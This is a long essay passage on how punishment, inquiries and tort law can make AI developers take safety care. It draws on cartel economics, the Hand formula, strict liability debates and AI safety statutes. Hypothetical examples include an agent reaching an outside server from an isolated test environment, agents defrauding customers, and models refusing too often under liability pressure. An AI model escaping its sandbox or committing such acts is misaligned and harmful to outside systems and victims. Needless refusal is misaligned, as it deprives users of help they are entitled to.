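If the developer takes care in this period, its prospects are worth b − c + δV − pK. If it neglects care for one period, they are worth b + δV − qK. Care pays only if the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

(q − p)K ≥ c

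The left side is the expected loss from neglect, which is the extra chance of a failure times the loss from being punished for it. This expected loss must be at least as large as the cost of care.

The least costly punishment that works is therefore K = c/(q − p). A careful developer still has a failure with probability p in each period, so it loses pK on average. If L stands for the likelihood ratio q/p, that loss equals c/(L − 1), and

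average earnings with care = b − c − c/(L − 1)

With b = 10, c = 2, p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the developer earns 7 on average. If outsiders could see its conduct, they would never need to punish a careful developer, which would then earn 8. It earns 1 less because outsiders can't see its conduct and so sometimes punish it for bad luck.

A rougher calculation that ignores discounting gives the same answer. The punishment has to cost the developer 10, which at average earnings of 7 a period means about 1.43 periods without customers. A careful developer earns 8 a period for an average of ten periods before a failure, then earns nothing for 1.43 periods, so it averages 7 a period overall. A careless developer earns 10 a period but fails after an average of only 3.33 periods. With the same punishment, it also averages 7, so it gains nothing by being careless.

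If failures are nearly as common with care as without it, with p = 0.24 and q still 0.3, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.25 and the loss rises to 8, which wipes out the developer's earnings. Even if users left for good after the first failure, a careful developer would do no better than a careless one. The careful developer would earn 8 per period for about 4.2 periods on average, and the careless one would earn 10 per period for about 3.3, so each would earn about 33 in total.

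In general, this kind of punishment cannot sustain care unless

b/c > L/(L − 1)

The right side shows how much punishing bad luck adds to the cost of care. With a likelihood ratio of 3, every dollar of care effectively costs the developer $1.50. With a ratio of 1.25, it costs $5, so a developer that earns only five times what it spends on care has no reason to take care.

Outsiders also have to choose the length of the punishment without knowing p and q exactly. If the punishment costs the developer 15 instead of 10, the developer stays careful and its earnings fall to 6.5 a period. If it costs 9, the developer earns slightly more by neglect (7.3 a period) than by care (7.1). It stops taking care, failures become three times as common, and users keep punishing it without making it careful. Outsiders who are unsure should therefore lean toward a longer punishment.

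### What an inquiry is worth

Suppose outsiders hold an inquiry after each failure. The inquiry finds fault in 70% of cases where the developer was careless and, mistakenly, in 10% of cases where the developer was careful. Users now leave only if the inquiry finds fault. A careful developer faces punishment with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in each period, and a careless one with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The likelihood ratio rises from 3 to 21, and the average loss falls from 1 to 0.1. The developer must still lose 10 from each punishment, but a careful developer is punished on average once every 100 periods instead of once every ten.

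The inquiry matters most when a failure is only weak evidence of a lack of care. The table keeps the chance of failure without care at 30% and changes only the chance of failure with care.

| Chance of failure with care | L if users punish every failure | Average earnings | L if users punish only findings of fault | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 7.93 | 210 | 7.99 |
| 10% | 3 | 7.00 | 21 | 7.90 |
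| 20% | 1.5 | 4.00 | 10.5 | 7.79 |
| 24% | 1.25 | 0 | 8.75 | 7.74 |

An inquiry is hardly worth holding in the first row, but in the last row the developer takes care if there is an inquiry and has no reason to if there isn't.

A milder form of the cartel's paradox remains. If the policy works, every developer is careful, so every finding of fault is a mistake. Outsiders who understand the policy know this, but they still have to act on the finding. Holmström describes the same oddity in employment contracts. The employer designs the contract so that the worker will make an effort, and therefore learns nothing about effort from the result. Yet the best contract pays the worker as if the employer were using the result to judge effort.

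Even an inaccurate inquiry can be useful. Holmstrom proved in 1979 that a further signal improves the contract if and only if it adds information about the agent's conduct beyond what the owner can infer from the result. Such a signal has some value if it is free, however noisy it is. He extended his machine repairman example to a machine that can also break down because of a component the repairman does not control. If the owner can find out which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when that component was not his responsibility.

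In the AI example, an inquiry that found fault in 70% of careless cases and 50% of careful ones would still cut the loss from 1 to about 0.6. If it found fault in 70% of both, the loss would stay at 1.

The calculation assumes that the inquiry is free, but it would be worth holding at any cost below 9, nearly a whole period's revenue, because it saves 0.9 a period and takes place only after a failure, once in ten periods. Holmstrom points out that investigating only after bad results is a common way to save money, and that investigating at random works too. If outsiders investigated half of all failures and doubled the punishment, the developer's average loss would still be 0.1. They could not keep investigating fewer failures and raising the punishment indefinitely, because a developer cannot lose more than its whole future business.

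Another assumption is that outsiders can randomise the punishment. The exact penalty in the first example was 1.43 periods, so users would have to decide by lottery whether to stay away for one period or two. It is hard to imagine the public holding such a lottery, but it would not hurt the developer, which here cares only about its average earnings. In Holmström's contracts, such lotteries are wasteful because the worker dislikes risk.

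Treating the error rates as fixed and known also favors the inquiry. In practice, a developer may hold the records that investigators need, and people who know that harm occurred may find fault too readily. If careless developers learned to keep impressive records, the 70% figure would fall and much of the benefit would disappear.

### Which failures to punish

Careful developers can lose less if users punish only the failures that most strongly suggest negligence, and punish them for longer. Suppose the 10% chance of failure with care is 9% from new kinds of attack and 1% from attacks already published online. Without care, the figures are 20% and 10%. If users punish every failure, a careful developer loses an average of 1 per period, as before. If they punish only failures from published attacks, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the average loss falls to 0.22. Each punishment must last twice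 as long, almost three periods, but a careful developer faces a tenth as many.

*Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) found that a similar principle governs the best cartel rules. A cartel whose members all behave alike can do as well as possible with only two levels of output and two ranges of prices. Pearce explained why in a 1992 survey, quoted in the blog post *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005). Punishing a wider range of prices more mildly is usually less efficient, because the wider range separates good conduct from bad less reliably. The firms therefore move after each period to either the best arrangement available or the worst. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990), by the same three economists, extended this all-or-nothing result to a much broader class of games. Pearce also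 reports that Porter, working with the original kind of trigger, often found it best for the cartel never to resume cooperation after the first price war.

For AI, the advice to punish rarely and severely depends on knowing which failures are strong evidence of negligence. If outsiders treat a model's failure against a published attack as such evidence, but careful developers' models also fail this way quite often, outsiders will impose their heaviest punishment on careful developers.

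### Telling one developer's failure from another's

In the cartel, a single price reflects every firm's conduct, so all of them suffer when it falls. The public might treat AI developers the same way, losing trust in the whole industry after any bad failure. Suppose there are ten developers, each with a 10% chance of failure with care and 30% without, and users abandon all of them whenever any one fails. If all ten are careful, the chance of at least one failure is 65%. If one stops taking care, that chance rises only to 73%, a likelihood ratio of 1.12. A developer would therefore profit from taking care only if it earned more than nine times what it spends on care. With b = 10 and c = 2, it earns only five times as much, so the policy fails.

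Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) showed in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that sufficiently patient players can come close to full cooperation if the public evidence differs depending on who deviated, which lets them tell deviators apart. They punish the suspect by shifting future gains to the other players instead of destroying those gains.

Most AI failures can be traced to a particular developer, and users can switch to a rival. If a careful developer loses an average of 1 per period to its own bad luck but gains about 1 from the bad luck of an equally careful competitor, its earnings return to roughly 8. The gain offsets the loss only if the competitor's product is a good substitute and the failure can be traced, which is often impossible when criminals have used several models in one attack.

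Firms can also be punished by having to pay money instead of losing customers. *Collusion Under Monitoring of Sales* studies cartels whose members see each other's sales but not their prices. In the cases it examines, punishing every firm equally cannot sustain any collusion, but collusion survives if firms that sold more than their quota compensate those that sold less. Cartels in citric acid and sodium gluconate used sales between members to provide this compensation. Demougin and Fishman's *Efficient budget balancing cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* similarly shows that side payments can remove the loss in the Green–Porter model when firms sell different products and observe several prices instead of one.

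A developer that paid its victims 10 after every failure would have the same reason to take care as one that lost 10 in business. It would still pay 1 a period on average for bad luck, but the victims would receive the money, and users would keep a product they valued. This is close to strict liability. But a developer cannot pay in full for harm that exceeds its assets.

### The railway cartel

The main historical test of the theory used the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain in the 1880s, before such agreements were illegal. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether ordinary changes in demand and cost could explain the movements in prices and shipments. Porter rejected that explanation in favour of one in which the railways switched between cooperation and competition. His estimates were close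 to Green and Porter's example of about one ten-week price war a year.

The theory predicts this kind of switching, but a cartel that kept collapsing because its members really cheated would also switch. Ellison (1994) re-examined the same cartel, looking among other things for signs of secret price cuts. He found some support for Green and Porter's theory over a rival theory in which price wars break out when demand is high.

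Other researchers have explained the price cuts differently. Ships on the Great Lakes competed with the railways once the ice had melted. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, found that the number of weeks left until the lakes opened helped to explain price cuts while they were closed. Cuts made in anticipation of that competition would not be punishments. Lobato and Walsh found that unexpected changes in demand and the entry of new firms mattered too. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, later rebuilt Porter's analysis with grain prices from Chicago and New York to account for changes in demand that the railways expected.

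*The JEC Revisited* treats the price wars as genuine breakdowns of the cartel, followed by fresh negotiations, and suggests that the railways' heavy debts made them unreliable partners. A cartel of express delivery companies, none of them in debt, had no breakdowns in the same period. The railway evidence makes Green and Porter's account plausible, but it cannot show that the railways were punishing one another for bad luck, because the data record prices and shipments and the theory depends on what the firms believed about each other.

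### Temporary punishment in the laboratory

Experimenters, unlike historians, can control what the players know. Rojas, in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, paired 288 students at the University of Massachusetts for 33 rounds of a simple cartel game. In each round, both players chose high or low output, and demand was randomly set to high, medium or low. In one version, players learned their own profit but not the state of demand. With one set of payoffs, a player who had kept output low and earned 2.10 could not tell whether demand had been low or the partner had cheated.

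Players cooperated much less often when they could not work out what their partner had done. Both players kept output low in 31% to 41% of cases, depending on the payoffs, compared with 51% to 71% when they could work it out.

The students did respond to bad results, but not with the temporary punishments for which the theory is known. Rojas compared what pairs did with the predictions of punishments of different lengths. A three-round punishment predicted about half of the outcomes correctly, while a permanent one predicted 62% with one set of payoffs and 72% with the other. Permanent punishment is also consistent with Green and Porter's theory, as Rojas notes, so the results are stronger evidence against short price wars than against punishing bad outcomes in general. The students behaved much the same under both sets of payoffs, although on the simplest assumptions only one set made such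 cooperation sustainable. Rojas found that allowing for the students' dislike of risk largely removes this discrepancy.

Another experiment, Feinberg and Snyder's *Collusion with secret price cuts* (2002), found even less cooperation. Players who could see each other's conduct punished undercutting and sometimes cooperated successfully afterwards. Those who could not seemed to give up on cooperation and settle for the competitive outcome. Rojas considers the experiment too small to support clear conclusions about demand shocks, but its general pattern agrees with his own results. He also describes work by Aoyagi and Fréchette in which players earned less as the public signal became noisier. Those players did use a threshold, applied only to the latest signal, to switch between cooperation and punishment.

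Students playing for small sums are a poor proxy for the customers and regulators of an AI company. Still, if people who cannot see each other's conduct tend towards lasting distrust, we should not expect the public to settle on a short, measured boycott by itself. In the AI example, lasting distrust would also leave the developer with no further reason to take care, because it would never regain its customers.

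### Who would punish an AI developer

Cartel members punish each other, and there are few enough of them to agree on what triggers a punishment and how long it lasts. An AI developer may have millions of users, who have no such agreement and don't all hear of the same failures. A regulator or a few large business customers could coordinate better. The suspension of Fable 5 showed how quickly a government can force a model off the market, although that order was not a fixed penalty for a bad result.

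Outsiders would also have to follow through on the punishment. In the cartel, a firm gains nothing by ending a price war on its own. The same is true in the AI example only if the developer must pay for care again in every period. A developer without customers would then spend nothing on safety, and a user who came back early would find an unsafe product. But many safeguards keep working after the developer has paid for them. If users believe that the developer was careful last month and that its safeguards are still in place, they have good reason to return at once, and no single user's absence affects the developer's incentives. A regulator faces a similar temptation, since the developer can offer an immediate improvement in return for leniency. A developer that expects leniency has less reason to take care.

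A simpler explanation may be that customers leave after a failure because they have learned what kind of company they are dealing with. In Green and Porter's theory, a low price never changes anyone's opinion of a firm. But users of AI models don't know beforehand which developers are careful, so they can reasonably think worse of one after a failure and leave because its product now looks more dangerous. They can do this without agreeing to punish the developer or needing the resolve to carry out a punishment.

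The two explanations lead to different behaviour. Under a Green–Porter policy, every failure brings the same punishment, however good the developer's record, and the punishment ends on schedule. If users are learning whether the developer is careful, a failure reduces their trust less when the record is good, and trust returns as evidence accumulates. Suppose a careful developer fails in 10% of periods and a careless one in 30%. A failure then lowers the probability that the developer is careful from 90% to 75%, but only from 99% to 97% if users were already more confident. Undoing the effect of one failure takes between four and five periods without another, and some users must keep using the product during that time to produce new evidence.

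Learning is fairer to careful developers because it takes their record into account, but it gives the most trusted ones the weakest incentive to take care. A developer that users are 99% sure is careful loses little from one failure and may be tempted to spend less on care. Under a Green–Porter policy, it would lose its customers after a failure for as long as a newcomer would.

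## How negligence law defines reasonable care for an AI developer

Unlike Green and Porter's cartel, a court hearing a negligence claim looks into whether the developer was at fault before making it pay. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. (Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation.) The details vary between states, but the general duty of care covers almost any activity that puts others at risk. It therefore applies to models that a company sells, uses only internally, or fails to protect from theft.

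### Duty, injury and causation

To win, the claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less than reasonable care, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. Each of these must be more likely true than not.

Duty is rarely in dispute. Choi explains that modern courts recognise a broad obligation not to create unreasonable risks to other people. The main exception is that a person often has no duty to prevent crimes by third parties unless that person made the danger worse. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from claims over foreseeable misuse of their products, and they expect states to disagree about the misuse of AI as well.

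The injury requirement excludes more AI failures, because negligence law readily compensates bodily harm and property damage but covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, and under existing doctrine nobody is liable. He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Until courts do so, a developer can win such a case even if it was careless.

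The claimant must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. If the developer carelessly skipped a safety test, the claimant has to show that the test would have led the developer to act differently, for example by delaying the release or adding a safeguard.

### The Hand formula

Most of the argument in an AI case is likely to be about breach, meaning whether the developer took reasonable care. The best-known test comes from a case about an accident in New York Harbor. On 4 January 1944, the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied up outside it. A tug's crew checked the lines badly, and all six barges broke adrift. The *Anna C* struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak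 and it sank.

Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the owner was negligent in leaving the barge unattended. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, when wartime traffic filled the harbour and crews were constantly moving barges. He rejected any general rule because the danger varies with the weather and the place, and an attendant must sometimes go ashore.

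Few precautions eliminate a risk completely. The useful comparison is therefore between the cost of one more precaution and the harm that this precaution would prevent:

B < (P without it − P with it) × L

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer could run a further $2 million test before a release that might cause $500 million of harm. If the test would cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.4%, it would prevent $3 million of harm on average (0.6% of $500 million), so omitting it is negligent. If it would cut the chance only to 0.8%, it would prevent $1 million on average, so omitting it is not negligent. Comparing the test's cost with the full expected harm of $5 million (1% of $500 million) would make omitting the test negligent in both cases, which is wrong in the second.

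If the developer runs the better test, a 0.4% chance of a $500 million harm remains. A second test, also costing $2 million, would halve that chance. It would prevent only $1 million of expected harm, so reasonable care does not require it. One such release in 250 will still cause the $500 million harm, even though the developer took reasonable care.

The answer can easily change with the estimates. If the potential harm were $200 million, the better test would prevent only $1.2 million in expected harm, and omitting it would be reasonable. The burden also includes the loss to users when a safeguard blocks harmless requests, not just the cost of the test. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, which flags more harmless coding requests than before, imposes this kind of burden.

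Jurors rarely do this calculation. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is most useful for making a dispute specific. A claimant should be able to name the precaution that the developer did not take, and both sides can then argue about its cost and likely effect.

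The barge case also shows the difference between breach and causation. An attendant could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, so Hand did not reduce the owner's compensation for the collision damage. But an attendant would have noticed the leak and called for help, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

The same problem can let a careless AI developer escape liability. Suppose the weaker test, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.8%, costs $500,000. It would prevent $1 million of expected harm, so skipping it is negligent. But 80 of every 100 harms that occur without the test would have occurred even with it, so a claimant who has only these statistics cannot show that the lapse probably caused the harm. If the developer had skipped the better test, the claimant could show this, because that test would have prevented 60 of the 100 harms.

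### What the developer should have foreseen

Hand's formula uses the probability that a reasonable developer would have estimated before the event, although courts have to work it out afterwards. Choi writes that the precise manner of an injury doesn't matter if the developer should have foreseen its general nature. The *Anna C*'s owner could not have known that this particular crew would mishandle the lines that afternoon, but Hand thought it predictable that someone would work carelessly in such a busy harbour.

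A developer can predict that someone will find another jailbreak, even though it cannot predict the wording. The failure is therefore foreseeable, but the developer is negligent only if a worthwhile precaution was also available.

Whether a failure counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. Every failure is foreseeable if the description is only "the model did something harmful", and almost none is if the description includes the exact software flaw and the sequence of commands. A sensible description has the level of detail that a developer uses to choose its precautions. For example, a developer testing a hacking agent can see the reason to disconnect the test machines from the internet without knowing which flaw the agent might exploit.

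Developers' own public statements can make it hard for them to argue that a failure was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many companies publicly acknowledge the possibility of serious misuse, which supports a finding that they foresaw it. A safety framework that lists cyberattacks among the risks to test for is similar evidence. Choi thinks the developer has a better argument that the harm was unforeseeable when someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves very differently. Ramakrishnan adds that a general-purpose model can be misused in far more ways than one that only diagnoses diseases or drives a car, which makes any particular misuse harder to anticipate.

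Reasonable foresight also depends on the state of the field. According to Choi, ignorance of a commonly used technique does not excuse a developer, but the law does not require developers to apply research that is not yet established in practice.

### Common practice as a yardstick

Courts often judge care by comparing it with what others in the industry do. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. A developer will struggle to argue that a precaution was too expensive when all its competitors paid for it.

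Following custom is a weaker defence. In the Second Circuit's *The Tj Hooper* (1932), an earlier case that Hand decided, tugs had lost their barges in a storm after missing radio weather warnings, because the only radios aboard were the crews' own and were not working. Hand noted that just one company had equipped its tugs with radios, so there was no general custom of doing so. But a suitable set was cheap, reasonably reliable and a great protection, and Hand held that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting such devices. He wrote that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

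This matters for AI because only a few companies build the most capable models. If they all skip the $2 million test that would prevent $3 million of harm, they are all negligent under Hand's formula, even though none looks careless compared with the others. A claimant would have to show that the test was available, affordable and likely to work, as the radios were. This is easiest when at least one developer already uses the test. If nobody has tried it, there may be little evidence of what it would cost or achieve.

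Hand did not think courts should always override custom. In the barge case, he left open whether an attendant had to stay aboard at night and suggested that harbour custom might settle the question.

Choi would give custom more weight. He notes that courts judge doctors and lawyers by the established practices of their profession, and accept minority schools of practice that most practitioners disagree with. He argues that this may suit AI better than a single standard of reasonable care, because methods are changing quickly and experts disagree about which are safest. Developers would still have to explain their practices in court, and courts could still condemn those that are obviously unacceptable. But a careless industry would largely set its own standard. Choi's approach is more persuasive where experts disagree about what works than where developers skip a well-known, useful precaution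 because of its cost.

### When a safety framework counts as evidence

A developer's own framework may promise precautions that few competitors take. American courts generally let a jury hear that a company broke its own safety rules, but do not treat this as proof of negligence. If they did, a company with stricter rules than the law requires would be worse off than one with no rules, and companies would soon write weaker rules.

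When a developer breaks a rule in its framework, how much that proves depends on why it adopted the rule. Suppose the framework says that agents may not have internet access during cyber tests because they might attack outside systems. The developer has identified the danger and a practical precaution, and has judged the precaution worth the burden. If it drops the rule to save a few days and an agent attacks an outside system, the framework is strong evidence on every part of Hand's formula. A rule that requires two managers to sign a form is much weaker evidence if the second signature would have made no difference.

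A promise may also create a new duty. Choi lists the assumption of a duty among the ways the law can oblige someone to act for another's protection. If a developer promises a hospital that it will monitor a model for dangerous errors, and the hospital drops its own checks as a result, the developer would find it hard to argue that the monitoring was optional.

Breaking a rule of conduct is different from failing to produce a model that behaves as intended. William Powers, a legal scholar quoted by Ramakrishnan, proposed that courts presume negligence when a product departs from its maker's specifications. This presumption works when one bottle has a crack that the others lack. Ramakrishnan doubts that it transfers directly to AI, where a flaw usually affects every copy of a model rather than just one. He suggests that courts could instead treat behaviour contrary to the developer's specific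 intentions as one possible sign of a malfunction, from which a jury may infer negligence.

### Laws that require developers to follow their frameworks

Negligence law offers no remedy for a broken promise that harms nobody. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, partly fills this gap. Since 1 January 2026, it has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Failure to comply can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even if no harm follows. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

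The developer in the earlier example, which promised four weeks of outside testing and released its model after three, could therefore face a claim from the attorney general if the promise was in its framework. The attorney general would not have to show that three weeks was too short. But the act gives developers a good deal of freedom over what to promise, and a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. Developers can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version with a justification.

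The act addresses catastrophic risks, so it would not cover most everyday failures. According to Ramakrishnan, its definition of these risks includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

New York's RAISE Act also requires safety frameworks and incident reports, as Ramakrishnan notes, and defines critical harm to include crimes that a model commits autonomously. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

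The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and companies can rely on a code of practice to show that they have done so. Those that sign the code's safety chapter commit to writing a safety framework, implementing it, and notifying the EU's AI Office of it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that has not signed must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties. A signatory that ignores its own framework weakens its evidence that it complied with the Act, and the European Commission can request documents and impose fines.

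These laws could also affect negligence claims. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that when a defendant has violated a statute meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. A victim in California might argue that a developer commits such a violation when it departs from the framework SB 53 requires. It is unclear whether courts would agree, because the statute leaves the developer to write the framework's rules.

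### Negligence or strict liability

Strict liability would avoid the question of fault, because the developer would pay for the harm however careful it had been. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that, in the simplest case, a developer would take the same care under strict liability as under negligence.

In the earlier example, the developer runs the better test under either negligence or strict liability. The test costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million harm from 1% to 0.4%. Under negligence, a developer that skips it faces an expected liability of $5 million, or $3 million if courts charge it only for harms the test would have prevented. If it runs the test, it pays $2 million and owes nothing for any harm that still occurs. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $5 million without the test and $4 million with it, half for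 the test and half for the remaining harm.

If courts apply the negligence standard accurately and developers respond rationally, every developer takes reasonable care, and the accidents that still happen are not due to negligence. In practice, developers misjudge risks, courts make mistakes and many victims never sue, so carelessness still causes some failures.

The two rules differ in who bears the remaining loss, which affects whether the developer releases the model at all. Suppose the developer would make $1 million from the release after paying for the test, while others can expect to suffer $2 million of harm. It would release the model under negligence but not under strict liability, which would make it pay for the harm. Preventing such releases is the main economic argument for strict liability. But if users would gain $3 million more from the model than they pay for it, the release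 is worthwhile for society, and strict liability would still prevent it.

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues for strict liability by comparing AI development with blasting and keeping a pet tiger. The law calls these activities abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and remain risky even when done carefully, and it makes those responsible pay for the harm regardless of fault. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, takes the same view of models that can attack computer systems. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from working out reasonable care from the latest research. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the abnormally dangerous category for activities that threaten physical harm, rather than data theft or financial loss.

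In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil adds that negligence law cannot deal with behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. If no precaution would have helped, a court cannot say that the developer should have taken one. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model may itself be the careless act. He cites a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites Lord Reid's remark in the English House of Lords case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951) that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. He thinks a developer that released a model knowing that it could not control a serious danger would be exposing itself to punitive damages. This answers Weil where the danger was large and apparent. It does not help the victim of a rare failure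 that followed a reasonable decision to release, whereas strict liability would.

Ramakrishnan's main argument is that strict liability discourages developers from providing benefits they are not paid for. Suppose a user asks a model what dose of a common medicine is safe. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it has reason to make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unreasonable. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes keeping strict liability and subsidising the benefits, as does Shavell. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not help, since the developer would still save money by refusing the question about medicine. The government would have to subsidise particular answers in particular circumstances, which is hardly practical.

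The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill from July, avoids much of this problem by covering only disasters. The developer of a highly capable model would be strictly liable if the model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It could not argue in its defense that the model acted on its own. A developer that released the model's parameters for anyone to download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Negligence law would continue to apply to smaller harms, including most of those in Ramakrishnan's examples.

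The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the company holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan would address this by letting juries infer negligence from an obvious malfunction. He also notes that having to prove fault encourages claimants to investigate and publicise what companies did, which helps others judge those companies. He does not consider this benefit decisive, because claimants who want punitive damages have a reason to investigate whether or not liability depends on fault.

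His more serious objection to strict liability for catastrophes is that a developer cannot pay more than it owns. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion can choose among three safety regimes, and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion. The table shows the cost of each regime plus the developer's expected damages, assuming that under negligence it owes nothing if its regime meets the standard.

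| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence, if courts require the advanced regime | Total under negligence, if courts require the comprehensive regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

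Under strict liability, the developer does best with the basic regime. Under negligence, it adopts the advanced regime if courts require it, as Ramakrishnan argues. But under Hand's formula, reasonable care means the comprehensive regime, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of harm on average. If courts require the comprehensive regime, the developer chooses the basic one and risks liability. Even with no safety regime, where Ramakrishnan puts the risk at 2%, the developer would lose only $100 million on average, so neither rule can make it spend $200 million.

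Weil has proposed an answer to this. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), an announcement of a talk he gave, mentions compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. On Ramakrishnan's figures, strict liability would make the comprehensive regime the cheapest choice once the developer's assets and insurance together exceeded $37.5 billion. Insurance would have this effect only if the premium fell when the developer took more care. The insurer would therefore need to know which precautions the developer was actually taking, which would require access to the company that other outsiders do not have.

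## Which evidence of conduct separates carelessness from bad luck

Even with full access to a developer, an insurer, a court or anyone else holding an inquiry would have to know what to look for, because large companies produce many safety documents and would produce most of them whether or not they were careful. As with failures, a decision or document is good evidence of carelessness only if careless developers make or produce one like it much more often than careful developers do.

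### Earlier warnings

A precursor incident is an earlier, usually smaller event that gave warning of the later failure. Suppose an agent reaches an outside server from a test environment that should have no internet connection, and does no damage. A careful developer would assign someone to investigate how the agent got through, then close the gap, test the repair and check its other test environments for the same fault. A careless one would close the report because nothing bad happened, or do nothing more than block that server.

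After such an incident, the developer can no longer call the danger remote. The probability of harm in Hand's formula has gone up, which may justify a precaution that wasn't justified before.

A developer may have ignored a warning innocently, because it had too many to investigate. If staff receive 2,000 reports of odd behaviour a month and can investigate 100, they will leave 1,900 alone, and one of those may later prove important. An inquiry should look at how the developer chose which reports to investigate. It was probably reasonable to leave a report that looked like hundreds of others, but it was unreasonable to leave a report of an agent on the open internet while investigating complaints about spelling.

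Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones fail to follow up on a specific, serious warning. If an outsider initially thought carelessness 50% likely, finding that a developer had failed to follow up on such a warning should raise that estimate to 94%.

A lack of recorded incidents is harder to interpret, because the developer may have had none or may not have looked for them. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. The inquiry can at least find out whether anyone was responsible for looking.

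### Tests and the developer's own procedure

An inquiry can compare the tests a developer planned with the tests it ran. A careful developer writes the plan before it sees any results, including the score that would stop the release. If it drops a test, it records the reason at the time. A careless developer may leave planned tests without results or explanation, or change the passing score after the model misses it. If managers announced the release date first and then shortened testing to fit, safety probably didn't determine how long testing lasted.

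An outsider can also estimate how much a developer weakened a test by shortening it. Suppose that four weeks of testing would have covered 4,000 independent attempts, but the developer stopped after one week and 1,000 attempts, with no failures. Dividing three by the number of attempts shows that the developer can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 330, whereas the full test, with no failures, would have ruled out rates above about 1 in 1,300. Adding more machines could make up for the lost weeks, but it would not help with problems that develop slowly, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot.

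Careful developers also change their test plans, perhaps because a test duplicates another, the software breaks, or early results are so bad that they withdraw the model without finishing. They depart from other procedures too, since no procedure fits every case. A single exception is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, and the full list of exceptions is more informative. A careful developer will sometimes have delayed a release or added an unplanned test. If every exception brought a release forward, it is hard to believe that each had its own good technical reason.

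### Objections

An overruled objection is not proof of carelessness, though news reports often treat it that way. Staff at any large developer will object to many releases, most of which will cause no disaster, so an inquiry after a failure is quite likely to find that somebody objected. It may even find more objections at a careful developer, where people expect their managers to listen.

The content of the objection and the reply to it matter more. "We are moving too fast" applies to almost any release, whereas "The agent can reach the internet through the package server" describes a fault that someone can check in an afternoon. A careful developer would have on file an answer to the second objection from someone with the authority to delay the release. If nobody answered it, or if the company had committed to the release before anyone read it, the company ignored a warning. The innocent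 explanation is that the managers considered the objection and had a sensible reason to disagree, but turned out to be wrong.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

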